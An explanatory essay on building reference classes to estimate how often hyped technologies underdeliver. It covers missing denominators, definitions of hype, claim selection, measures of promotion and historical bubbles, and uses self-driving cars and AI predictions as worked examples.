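# Defining hype and underdelivery when building a reference class of technologies

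## Why a list of failed technologies is not yet a base rate

Reference class forecasting predicts how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster gathers past cases, called the reference class, and calculates the share that had a given outcome, called the base rate. Planners use the method mainly to estimate the cost and duration of large construction projects. People arguing about artificial intelligence often use a looser version. They name earlier technologies that disappointed after companies and the press promoted them heavily, and infer that AI will probably disappoint too.

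How much we can infer from a list of failed technologies depends on how the list was compiled and what it counts as "hype" and "underdelivery". Hype here means unusually strong public promotion of a technology's future, regardless of how the technology turned out. A technology underdelivers when it falls short of a specific promise, by a stated measure and within a stated time.

### How the method works

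The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of the method in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a planning tool. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes (how many went well or badly, and by how much), and places the new project in that distribution. For example, past forecasts of the cost of rail projects were off by 44.7% on average, so a planner estimating the cost of a new railway would start from that record rather than from the confidence of the project's own engineers.

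Reference class forecasting assumes that a new case will perform like past ones unless there is a reason to adjust the forecast. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments only on strong evidence, because each one can reintroduce the optimism that the method is meant to remove.

Kahneman liked to explain the idea with a story, which Flyvbjerg retells. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many more months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that the others the expert could recall had all taken between seven and ten years to finish. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, but hardly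 anyone used the curriculum.

The expert's 40% came from memory, so it was rough, but it was a base rate because the expert had considered all the comparable teams, both those that finished and those that gave up. If the expert had been asked only which teams gave up, the answer would have been a list of names, and the team could have learned nothing from it about its own chances.

### The missing denominator

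Lists of disappointing technologies usually answer that other question. Eden (2026), in *This time is different*, names twenty, including 3D television, jetpacks, the metaverse and NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items), and complains that the people who were excited about them now talk the same way about AI. Jenson (2025), in *Hype is a Business Tool*, recalls quadraphonic stereo, 3D printing, virtual reality and cryptocurrency before taking a more sober view of language models. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, compares today's promises of an "Intelligence Age" with a similar forecast that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, and with the now-abandoned virtual university campuses that a South Korean journalist toured in the metaverse.

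Eden expects AI to be part of the future, as one technology among many, and Jenson denies that it is doomed. Neither calculates a failure rate, but a reader of Eden's list could easily do so and would get 20 failures out of 20 technologies, or 100%.

That 100% failure rate is uninformative. Each technology is on the list because Eden judged that it had disappointed, so a successful one could not have appeared there. The rate would be 100% whether nearly all hyped technologies failed or hardly any did. A longer list would not help. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum for a reference class. Eden's list just reaches that minimum, but a list of two hundred flops would also produce a 100% failure rate. The class also needs hyped technologies that succeeded.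 *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) similarly requires project planners to include both successful and unsuccessful past projects so that they consider the whole range of outcomes.

A commenter under Eden's post noticed that the internet was missing from the list. The commenter wrote that it too was a bubble for a few years in the late 1990s, and that it spread everywhere after the crash. By any ordinary standard, the internet was a hyped technology that delivered.

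A list of successes is just as easy to write. Ruben's *Why AI Will Fail* collects dismissive remarks about inventions that later succeeded, including television and penicillin. The failure rate in this list is 0%, again because of how the examples were chosen, and the list is no better a guide to AI than Eden's.

The quantity that both sides need is a fraction:

failure rate = U / H

Here H is the number of technologies that met some definition of hype, and U is the number of those that underdelivered. A list of flops supplies part of U and leaves H blank. Suppose that Eden's twenty really were all the hyped technologies of their period that underdelivered. If five others had received as much promotion and had delivered, the failure rate would be 20/25, or 80%. With twenty successes it would be 50%, and with eighty it would be 20%. Nothing in the list helps anyone choose between these figures.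 (Nor are the twenty likely to be all the failures, since people forget some flops altogether.)

Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) comes closer to a denominator than most essays of this kind. It contrasts the Segway scooter, the metaverse and cryptocurrency with railways, flight, the internet and container shipping, which it says did change societies. But these are only examples, and nobody has counted how many technologies of each sort there were.

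Part of Eden's complaint is that the same enthusiasts said the same thing every time. That is a fair point to raise against a forecaster, but it needs its own denominator, which is everything those enthusiasts ever promoted. Someone who was thrilled by 3D television may well have been thrilled by smartphones too.

### Four choices inside the fraction

Even after someone adds the successes, the base rate can't be calculated until "failed" and "technology" are defined, and reasonable definitions can differ widely. Eden concedes that everything on the list except Quibi, a short-lived video service, still exists in some form. If "failed" means "disappeared", the failure rate among Eden's twenty therefore drops from 100% to 5%. Even the 5% is debatable, because Google closed its game-streaming service Stadia in 2023. A strict reader would count that as a second disappearance, unless the entry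 stands for game streaming in general. Another of the twenty, Beanie Babies, is a line of soft toys, which some readers would not count as a technology.

Kahneman's curriculum teams show the same thing with better data. 40% of them failed if failure means giving up, but all of them failed if it means taking longer than 30 months, the longest estimate from anyone on Kahneman's own team. Even the quickest to finish took seven years.

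Anyone who wants to fill in U and H for hyped technologies has to settle four things:

- whose claims about the technology count as the promise;
- how much promotion is enough to call the technology hyped;
- how long to wait between the promise and the verdict, a period known as the observation window;
- how to score a partial success, meaning a technology that met some of the promise, or met it late, in a smaller market or through a different technology.

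In practice, the choices of claims and promotion used to set H interact with the choices of waiting time and scoring used to set U. An inventor and an investor may promise different things of the same device, so changing whose claims are counted can turn a success into a failure. A longer window can change H as well as U if the scorer excludes technologies that have not yet had their full time.

Two careful coders (the people who classify the cases) could disagree about smart glasses, which are on Eden's list. Google Glass displayed data over whatever its wearer was looking at. The engineering was impressive, but as Prospect recounts, people hated the idea that wearers might be recording them, and Glass became embarrassing to wear. One coder might take Google's claims for Glass as the promise, allow five years, and ask whether ordinary people took to the product. They did not, so this coder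 would record underdelivery. Another might take the wider claim, common among technology writers at the time, that people would come to wear computers on their faces, and judge it on present evidence. Pixel Envy's *The Exact Same Things Were Said About Smart Glasses Ten Years Ago* discusses sales figures for Meta's newer glasses of two million since 2023 and three million in a single later year, with a forecast of twenty million for the year after that. On those numbers, the second coder would record a partial success. According to Prospect, the next few years will show whether smart glasses succeed, and a coder who agreed would leave them out of the fraction for now.

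Both coders are correct because they answered different questions. If the second coder does not count partial successes as failures, this one entry changes the failure rate on a list of twenty by five percentage points. A handful of similar cases would matter more than most of what people argue about in such lists.

The measure of success can be so strict that almost any technology fails it. OpenMind's *Blinded by the Hype* compares the revenue of newer technologies with that of the winners of the dot-com boom, when e-commerce reached $446 billion by 2000 (in 2020 dollars). Video streaming, at $70 billion, counts as a disappointment by that standard, which most people would find odd. This is a coherent test of whether new technologies match the commercial scale of old ones, but a failure rate based on it isn't comparable with one based on whether people use the technology.

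### One technology, several base rates

Even after settling all four choices, the forecaster must still decide which past technologies are similar enough to the new one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* introduces it through the view that a probability is simply a proportion within a class. Its example is the author's own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor. The proportion who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups, so the view gives no single answer for his chance.

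A correct proportion can also fail to be useful. The same entry imagines a class that consists of its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of the members are under seven feet tall, but it would be strange to use that to guess anybody's height. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that all the main interpretations of probability run into a version of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief instead of a proportion.

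For technologies, the effect on the numbers can be large. The invented figures below describe forty hyped technologies, all scored under one set of rules. The forecaster then groups the technologies by their main customers.

| Reference class | Hyped (H) | Underdelivered (U) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty technologies | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Sold mainly to consumers | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Sold mainly to businesses | 15 | 4 | 27% |

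A new product that sells to both groups belongs in the first row, but could arguably go in either of the other two. All three rates are correct. AI products are in this position, and people disagree about which row to put them in.

The May 2026 blog post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* describes a study of mass transit projects in the United States. The study used a clustering program to group the projects by features such as track length, number of stations and the share of the line underground, rather than by the usual labels, such as "light rail" and "metro". Here too, the distributions of costs and delays changed with the grouping, as did the safety margin that a planner would have added to a budget.

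The advice on choosing a class stops short of a rule. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, who recommend a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable. These aims conflict, since every extra condition on similarity removes cases. In an example from Lovallo and Kahneman, a manager plans a chemical plant that will make a familiar product by an untried process. Plants of any kind that used an untried process may predict the outcome better than the more obvious class of plants that make the same product, because the novelty of the process may matter more than the product. Flyvbjerg, who is generally enthusiastic about the method, grants that the right class is harder to find when a project introduces an unfamiliar technology.

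*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes a great many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to keep the reference class problem small across the whole set. Those tools cannot settle the problem for an individual case, such as whether AI will live up to its promotion, so they offer little help here.

In Walker's 2023 interview *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, Kahneman said that he was no longer the expert on the question and offered what Flyvbjerg "probably would tell you": "Pick more than one reference class to which this problem belongs." If the statistics of the different classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right; if not, the forecaster has more thinking to do. In the invented example, where the figures are 80% and 27%, the forecaster should find out why consumer products did so much worse and whether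 the reason applies to the new product.

Agreement between reference classes is reassuring only if each class could have produced a different failure rate. Lists of failed gadgets, failed software and failed energy technologies all have a 100% failure rate, but they don't provide a base rate because they include only failures.

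## What counts as hype and whose claims are scored

A list of hyped technologies can show a 100% failure rate, even if its compiler looked for successes, when the compiler's definition of "hype" already includes disappointment. People who study technology mainly define hype as either a surge of attention or exaggeration, and either definition can depend on whether the technology later delivered.

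### Attention and exaggeration

The attention definition comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about a technology's future bring it money, staff and allies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) takes this approach and compares the hypes around internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductivity, which followed different patterns. Researchers in this field don't treat hype as simply a mistake. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) argues that the promoters of a new biotechnology almost have to exaggerate at the start, because a modest promise would not attract the investors and partners they need.

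Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defends the other definition, that hype is communication that exaggerates the benefits of some science or technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not support. One example is a 2016 Washington Post story whose headline described researchers as "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had 18 patients and tested only whether the treatment was safe, so it could not show that the treatment worked.

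Media attention and exaggeration often occur together, but not always, so *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) calls a wave of media coverage "discursive" hype and an exaggerated tone "semantic" hype.

The exaggeration definition becomes circular if a coder decides whether a claim was exaggerated by checking whether it came true. A technology that companies promoted just as heavily, but that did what they promised, is excluded because the promotion turned out to be accurate. Every hyped technology then underdelivered by definition, so U equals H and the failure rate is 100% for any period and any industry.

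The attention definition can go wrong in a similar way. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon's *Technology hypes* describes hype as an increase in attention and confidence followed by a decrease. The consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" also includes a fall. In the 2013 wording reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *Hype Cycles 2013*, a "Peak of Inflated Expectations" is followed by a "Trough of Disillusionment", when interest wanes because experiments and implementations fail to deliver. Gartner's cycle allows for a later recovery, but a technology that drew more and more attention and worked would never have gone through a hype cycle. A coder who wants an unbiased H should count only the rise in attention and ignore what followed.

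To judge whether a claim was exaggerated, the coder reads only material that existed on the date of the claim and decides whether it supported the claim. This fits Intemann's definition, which depends on what people could reasonably infer "given the evidence we have so far". A claim can therefore count as exaggerated even if it later comes true, perhaps because of a new discovery, and a well-supported claim can fail without having been exaggerated.

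The invented figures below show how this affects the failure rate. They describe forty heavily promoted claims, half of which went beyond the evidence available at the time.

| Definition of hype | Claims (H) | Failed (U) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Heavily promoted, and beyond the evidence of the time | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Heavily promoted, and disappointing in the end | 20 | 20 | 100% |

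The 75% is a real finding, because five of the exaggerated claims came true and more could have. But it is the answer to a narrower question than the 50% is. Before applying it to a claim about AI, one must show that the claim also goes beyond today's evidence, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

Coders will also disagree about how much evidence a claim needed. Intemann argues that this depends partly on the harm the claim would do if it were false. In 2020 several heads of government promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on a few small studies. Intemann considers this far too little evidence, given the drug's side effects and the patients who already depended on it. The biologist Patricia Hunt warned the public about BPA, a chemical used in plastics, based on limited evidence from mice. Industry representatives called her warning alarmist,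 but Intemann suggests that the possible harm to babies may have justified speaking early.

Some definitions of hype are so broad that they hardly separate one promise from another. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts as AI hype any claim about a system's performance or capabilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. That standard is reasonable for claims about what a system can do now, but almost no forecast could meet it, so a coder who applied it to promises would label nearly all of them hype. It is safer to define hype by the amount of promotion, which a coder can measure, and to record exaggeration separately.

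Whoever builds the list also has to decide whether to include frauds. Intemann would rather not call the claims of the blood-testing company Theranos hype, because the company made up results. That distinction makes sense for someone writing rules for science communication, but removing frauds biases the list toward successes. Investigators usually expose a fraud after the product has failed. A founder who bluffed and then got the product to work may never be found out, so that product stays on the list as a success.

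### Who makes the promises

Brown observes that promises about biotechnology become bolder the further they get from the laboratory. Researchers qualify their findings in a journal article, drop most of the qualifications in the press release, and lose control of the wording when reporters cover the story. The hype score therefore depends heavily on whose version the coder uses.

Scientists and inventors know the technical obstacles best, but they need money to overcome them. They tend to promise that something will work, or that a discovery will lead to a treatment, and say less about cost or demand. Healthy Debate (2015) reports a study in the British Medical Journal that found exaggerated statements in more than a third of 462 press releases from leading UK universities. Brown and a colleague interviewed members of the British body that oversaw research on animal-to-human organ transplants.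 One member recalled that a prominent scientist had talked as if clinical trials would start "next week". The member thought the drug company Novartis had believed it.

Companies have products and shares to sell, so they are more likely to name a product and a launch date. Investors care more about scale. Venture capital funds back companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) links this to promises that a technology will "disrupt" a market or replace a whole chain of suppliers. Industry analysts, who sell advice to firms deciding what to buy, often put a number on the promise, such as the size of a market in a given year, which makes their claims easy to score. But analysts also benefit from having a new category of product to rank.

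Journalists pass on other people's promises more often than they make their own. In an interview for Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, the political scientist Jascha Bareis describes a reporter who repeats a very big statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to get clicks. Reporters can also attract readers by announcing that a technology is finished.

Governments want to justify spending and show voters a benefit, but their promises can be modest. Brown describes a 2003 British government paper on genetics that committed £10 million to gene therapy research over three years and suggested that regulators might grant clinical licences within five to ten years. Enthusiasts had once expected gene therapy to replace conventional drugs. Brown could already see in 2003 that it had found only niche uses, so the enthusiasts' promise looked unlikely to be met when it was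 still too early to score the government's.

### Four claims about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how much the verdict on a technology can depend on whose claims are scored. Thais quotes Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, as calling self-driving almost "a solved problem" in 2015. In 2017 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for such cars, said "we can realize this vision" and added "right now". By 2022 the journalist Max Chafkin had concluded that "self-driving cars are going nowhere". Thais, a university researcher, wrote in 2024 that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were still "beyond the immediate horizon" of the technology.

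Meanwhile Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was growing. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid driverless rides a week and operating in ten US markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In the autumn Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five cities.

Huang's claim failed, since "right now" does not allow for a delay of several years. Musk gave no deadline, so a coder who allowed five years would record a failure, while one who scored the claim in 2026 might record a partial success. Driverless taxis exist, but most car owners still drive themselves. Chafkin's forecast was wrong because it was too pessimistic. Thais's "immediate" is vague, but the sentence already looked too pessimistic in the year it was published, when Waymo was taking paying passengers in several cities.

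So self-driving cars underdelivered if the coder scores what executives promised in the 2010s, but did better than expected if the coder scores what a journalist and a researcher wrote a few years later. The result also depends on which company's promises are scored. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise, owned by General Motors, launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 and took its cars off the streets in 2023 after its handling of an accident. A coder who followed Cruise's promises would have recorded a failure while Waymo was expanding.

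### Choosing one promise for each technology

A heavily promoted technology attracts many promises, so the coder needs a rule for choosing which one to score. The table below lists five hypothetical technologies. Each promise is the percentage of households predicted to use the technology after ten years, and the last column shows the actual percentage.

| Technology | Strongest claim | Median claim | Official target | Most repeated claim | Actual use |
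|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| E | 60 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| **Failure rate** | **100%** | **60%** | **20%** | **80%** | |

The technologies and their results are the same throughout, yet the failure rate runs from 20% to 100%.

Scoring technologies against their strongest claim can never give a lower failure rate than the other rules, because a technology that meets its boldest promise also meets all the weaker ones. More thorough research also tends to raise the failure rate under this rule, because a coder who collects more claims is likely to find a more extreme one. Heavily promoted technologies have more claims to collect, so the rule can make promotion look like a cause of failure when it has only given the coder more claims to choose from. Casual lists probably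 lean towards the strongest claim anyway, because it is the one people remember.

One excitable promoter has little effect on the median claim, but deciding which claims to include is difficult. If forty newspapers print the same press release, the coder should count it once, because counting every copy would pull the median towards the most repeated claim.

Official targets are easy to document and usually have a date. They tend to be lower because managers and lawyers have to approve them, although a start-up that is raising money may set them high. Promoters also revise them. Thais notes that Musk has repeatedly had to walk back or qualify claims about Tesla's self-driving features. The coder should use the target that was in force when the technology entered the list, because few technologies would count as failures if their targets could be revised after every miss.

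The most repeated claim is closest to what the public heard. If Brown is right about how promises spread, that claim will usually be bolder than the official target, so scoring it will give a higher failure rate.

The best rule depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An investor deciding how far to trust company plans needs official targets. Someone asking whether newspaper readers should discount coverage of a new technology needs the most repeated claims. A forecaster who mixes the rules, using an official target for one technology and a wild quotation for the next, can't answer either question.

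### Why a name is not enough

All of these rules select a claim, because a technology's name alone, such as "virtual reality", contains no promise to score. Each case's record should therefore include the claimant, the date, the predicted result, the measure and the deadline.

Names are also unreliable for counting technologies. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, notes that "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins" have all stood for similar ideas about using sensors and mapping software in urban areas. Michalec argues that a new name helps innovators avoid old criticisms and begin another round of promotion. A list organised by name might count these as three failures, or treat the latest version as a new technology with no record. Conversely, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, point out that the broad labels "nanotechnology" and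 "synthetic biology" each cover technologies with different uses and technical difficulties, which might be better treated separately. One verdict on the label would hide any differences in how those technologies turned out.

Scoring claims creates a new risk that one much-discussed technology will dominate the results. Suppose a coder finds thirty failed claims about one flop and one successful claim about each of ten other technologies. Then 75% of the claims failed (30 of 40), but only 9% of the technologies did (1 of 11). The coder can avoid this by choosing one claim per technology, or by keeping all the claims and weighting them so that each technology counts equally.

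### Vague and hedged claims

Many promises are too vague to score. Löffler and colleagues describe a framework for sorting scientists' predictions about quantum technology, which range from "faster computation" to "simulating nitrogen fixation". They explain that scientists use vague predictions to "cast a wider net", because naming a very specific use can exclude people who might otherwise be interested. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, which are nearly impossible to check now.

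Some coders discard vague claims like these, and this choice can affect the failure rate as much as the rule for selecting a promise does. Suppose that 20 of 50 claims are vague and that 18 of the 30 specific ones failed. If coders drop the vague claims, the failure rate is 18/30, or 60%. If they count the vague claims as met, because something roughly like them happened, it is 18/50, or 36%. If they count the vague claims as failures, it is 38/50, or 76%. Discarding vague claims is usually best, but the resulting base rate covers only specific promises. Coders should report how many claims they dropped so that readers can calculate the other two figures.

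A quotation can contain two promises, and its score can depend on which one the coder picks. In 1992 the biologist Walter Gilbert predicted that people would one day put their DNA sequence on a CD and say "here is a human being, it's me". The storage was always going to be the easier promise to meet, because three billion DNA bases, at two bits each, take up 750 megabytes, or roughly one CD. But Gilbert also implied that the sequence would explain the person, and a coder who scored that promise instead would record a failure rather than a success. Brown quotes the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, who wrote in 2000 that "almost no one would make such a provocative claim" any longer.

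Hedges need more care than vagueness because companies include some of them for legal reasons. In a notice attached to a January 2000 press release, PE Corporation, the parent of the gene-sequencing company Celera Genomics, warned that words such as "believe", "expect" and "potential" marked forward-looking statements, and listed risks that could make the results differ. A 1995 US law gives companies that do this some protection from lawsuits. In Brown's view, such companies "want their cake and they want to eat it too". If a coder let the notice cancel the promise above it, few companies that publish such notices could ever be counted as underdelivering.

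A "may" or "could" inside the promise itself makes the promise hard to score. "This drug could cure diabetes" remains true, in a sense, even if the drug cures nobody. One workable rule is to score "will", "plan to" and "expect to" as promises, and to set aside "may" and "could" unless the speaker gives a probability. If a speaker gives many predictions a 70% chance, the coder can check whether about 70% of them came true. The coder should choose the rule before scoring, because loose wording leaves room to be generous or harsh, as arguments over the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions have shown.

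Hype can also occur without an explicit promise. Intemann describes news stories about athletes whose injuries were treated with injections of platelet-rich plasma, a concentrate made from the patient's own blood. Most of the stories did not say that science supported the treatment. They quoted the athletes' praise and did not mention the lack of good evidence that it worked for most such injuries. The coverage was heavy enough to count as hype, but a coder would struggle to find a sentence in it to score.

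### Several promises called AI

People who ask whether AI will live up to the hype may have different promises in mind. Thais cites a 2022 prediction that language models would soon replace human writers in various fields. This is a claim about what employers and customers will choose to use, so a list of hyped products, including the successes, could help assess it. Products sold to businesses would probably be more relevant than gadgets.

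Investors have made a different bet, that AI companies will earn back the money spent on them. In Hendrix's interview, Belsunces Gonçalves doubts that the companies can. It is useful to compare this bet with earlier investment booms. Investors can lose money on a technology that later succeeds, as many did with the internet.

Musk has made much stronger claims. In a clip that Hendrix played in March 2026, Musk said that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He said it would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. The claims have dates, though a coder would still have to decide what "smarter" means. The best reference class for them is earlier dated forecasts of what machines would be able to do, such as Marvin Minsky's in 1970 and Musk's own about self-driving.

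Belsunces Gonçalves describes an even larger promise, that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) will transform civilisation. Without a deadline, this promise can never be judged to have failed, so it cannot be counted in a failure rate.

Most lists of failed hype consist of products, and many of those products worked. 3D televisions showed pictures in three dimensions, but few people wanted to watch them. Such failures are some evidence about whether the public will pay for a new AI gadget, but very little about whether Musk's predicted dates are right.

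## Measuring how heavily a technology was promoted

A coder who defines hype by the amount of promotion needs a way to measure it. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) mentions attempts based on news coverage, academic publications and web searches. A coder could also use investment, share prices or the judgements of industry analysts. Each of these reflects more than promotion, and some have existed for only about twenty years.

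| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Where usable data begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press mentions | How often readers came across the technology | Tone, and promotion outside the press | 19th century or earlier, in digitised newspapers |
| Searches and page views | Public curiosity | What prompted the curiosity | 2004 for Google searches, 2007 for Wikipedia views |
| Venture investment | Money that promoters persuaded backers to commit | Work inside large companies and governments | Patchy before the 1970s |
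| Share prices | Expected profits | Technologies without a specialist listed company | 1920s for US databases, patchy before that |
| Patents and papers | Research effort | Publicity | 19th century for patents, about 1900 for papers |
| Analysts' placements | What advisers told corporate buyers | Technologies the analysts left out | 1995 for Gartner's hype cycle |

### What the measures pick up

Press mentions go back furthest and come closest to what the public was told, but an article about a technology may be critical of it. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed AI coverage in three leading US daily newspapers and found that it was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. A raw count of articles would treat warnings as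 promotion, so a coder should read a sample and estimate what share of the coverage passes on promoters' claims.

The count should also cover only the early rise in attention, because failures later attract bad press and successes attract coverage when people use them. The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle originally showed "visibility". Gartner changed the label in 2009, partly because a technology in the trough can still be highly visible due to negative press, according to the explanation quoted in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*.

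Searches and page views show whether people took an interest. *Cosmos 1.0* (2025) uses trends in Wikipedia page views to build a "Technology Awareness Index" for a large set of emerging technologies. This works only for recent cases, and a view may come from an investor, a customer trying to fix a product or a student doing homework. The project also estimates when each technology first appeared using Google Books, which reaches much further back and could help a coder date older cases.

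The advantage of using venture investment as a measure is that it shows somebody believed the promise enough to pay for it. But the total also depends on how much money investors have available. Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, calculate that venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. A start-up with the same pitch would probably have raised more in 2000 than in the early 1990s.

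Patents and papers are easy to count, but they mostly record work rather than promotion. The 2014 paper on research impact treats the rate of patent filing as a proxy for a technology's impact, which it equates with hype. But engineers can file thousands of patents on a manufacturing process that no newspaper mentions. The counts are also least reliable for young technologies, which have few publications and changing names. Rotolo and colleagues describe a slower alternative, in which researchers read news articles, editorials, reviews and technology roadmaps to find out what people expected.

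A coder can avoid that reading by using analysts' placements of technologies on hype cycles. According to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), Gartner publishes around 100 hype cycles covering about 1,900 technologies. However, analysts who place a technology in the "trough" are judging the technology as well as its publicity, so the lists are more useful for finding cases than for measuring promotion.

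Press mentions are the only practical measure for a list that covers more than a century. If the list begins in 2004, a coder can compare several measures and look closely at the technologies for which they give different results.

Chowdhury and Marler (2024) warn that inaccurate or excessive hype leads companies and the US government into poor decisions. Their six-page commentary for RAND, a US policy research organisation, *Understanding and Measuring Hype around Emergent Technologies*, calls for a comprehensive way to assess the hype that public discourse generates. They consider current methods insufficient for developing policies to manage hype, so they describe an approach of their own.

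Setting a policy against excessive hype is harder than building a reference class, because someone has to decide how much hype is excessive, and counting articles isn't enough to decide that. A forecaster only needs to rank past technologies by how heavily people promoted them, and a crude measure may be good enough if it is equally crude for every case.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A crude measure of promotion is usually cruder for some technologies than for others. Suppose a coder uses an absolute threshold and calls a technology hyped if at least 1,000 newspaper articles mentioned it in its first year. Digital archives hold far more articles from recent decades, so recent technologies pass this threshold more easily. A relative threshold, such as the most-mentioned tenth of the technologies introduced that year, selects the same share of technologies from each year.

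The invented figures below come from two lists of 100 technologies each, one from 1985 and one from 2015.

| Threshold | Hyped, 1985 | Failed | Hyped, 2015 | Failed | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 articles | 4 | 2 | 36 | 26 | 28/40 = 70% |
| Top tenth for the year | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10/20 = 50% |

The absolute threshold produces a higher failure rate here because nine-tenths of its cases come from 2015. That rate mostly describes recent technologies, some of which may need more time to succeed.

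A relative threshold, such as the top tenth, classifies ten technologies in a list of 100 as hyped even if nobody was excited about anything that year. It also requires a full list of the year's technologies, and the number classified as hyped depends on the list's length. If the coder adds 100 obscure inventions to the 2015 list, that number rises from ten to twenty, although no technology was promoted more heavily.

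The coder can also divide the number of articles that mention a technology by the total number published that year. If 300 articles out of a million mentioned one technology in 1985, and 1,500 out of ten million mentioned another in 2015, the later technology had five times the coverage but half the share. The coder can set a fixed threshold for the share, which allows more technologies to count as hyped in some years than in others.

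*The Hype Index* (2025) measures news attention to companies. Its unadjusted version consistently ranks Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia as the most hyped of 15 large technology companies, but heavy coverage is to be expected because they are among the most valuable companies in the world. A second version adjusts for market value to show when a company gets more attention than its size would suggest. Technologies have no equally obvious measure of size. A coder could use the sales of the industry that a technology is supposed to change, but would have to use sales at the time of the promise, because later sales depend on whether the technology succeeded.

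Raw counts also favour consumer products, because general newspapers write for people who might buy a new television and seldom for buyers of industrial catalysts. Some technologies also make better stories. Goldfarb and Kirsch remark that human flight was easier to tell a story about than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.

This bias can change the failure rate a good deal. In the earlier invented example of forty technologies, 20 of the 25 consumer products and 4 of the 15 business products failed, or 60% overall. If requiring a minimum level of press coverage keeps all the consumer products but only four business products, one of which failed, the failure rate rises to 21/29, or 72%. The coder can reduce the bias by also searching the trade press, or by ranking consumer and business products separately.

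### Fifty-eight major innovations

*Bubbles and Crashes* is the most complete worked example of this kind of coding. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 to find out why some set off financial speculation and others did not.

Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish a boom and bust, which is a large rise in share prices followed by a fall, from a bubble. Economists usually say that a bubble occurs when prices depart from an asset's real value, meaning the profits it will eventually bring. But someone can nearly always find a story that justifies the price of a young company. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore call a boom and bust a bubble if many novice investors entered the market at the time and identifiable narratives about the technology accompanied it. A coder can look for both conditions without knowing what the shares were really worth.

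They argue that four factors make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty, especially about which companies will profit and how;
- "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend closely on the technology and whose shares people can buy;
- narratives that lead investors to similar beliefs about the technology's future;
- novice investors.

Narratives and novices appear both in this list and in the definition of a bubble, so they accompany bubbles partly by definition. Boom and bust episodes provide a fairer test, because prices alone define them.

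Electric arc lighting shows how the factors work together. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and the press covered it widely. Cleveland had no bubble, even though the technology was impressive and nobody knew how best to make money from it. Wealthy local businessmen financed Brush's company, and its shares hardly traded. In London, the stock exchange listed smaller companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they could not yet afford. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the shares of the British Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

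Goldfarb and Kirsch relied heavily on newspapers of the time, partly because no comprehensive database of share prices covers the early years of the telephone or the steel industry. They doubt they could have done the work before libraries digitised old newspapers. By reading the articles, they also learned things that a count would have missed. For example, American journalists wrote about the magic of electric light, while British journalists also wrote about it as an investment. Measuring promotion in the United States could therefore give a different result from measuring it in Britain.

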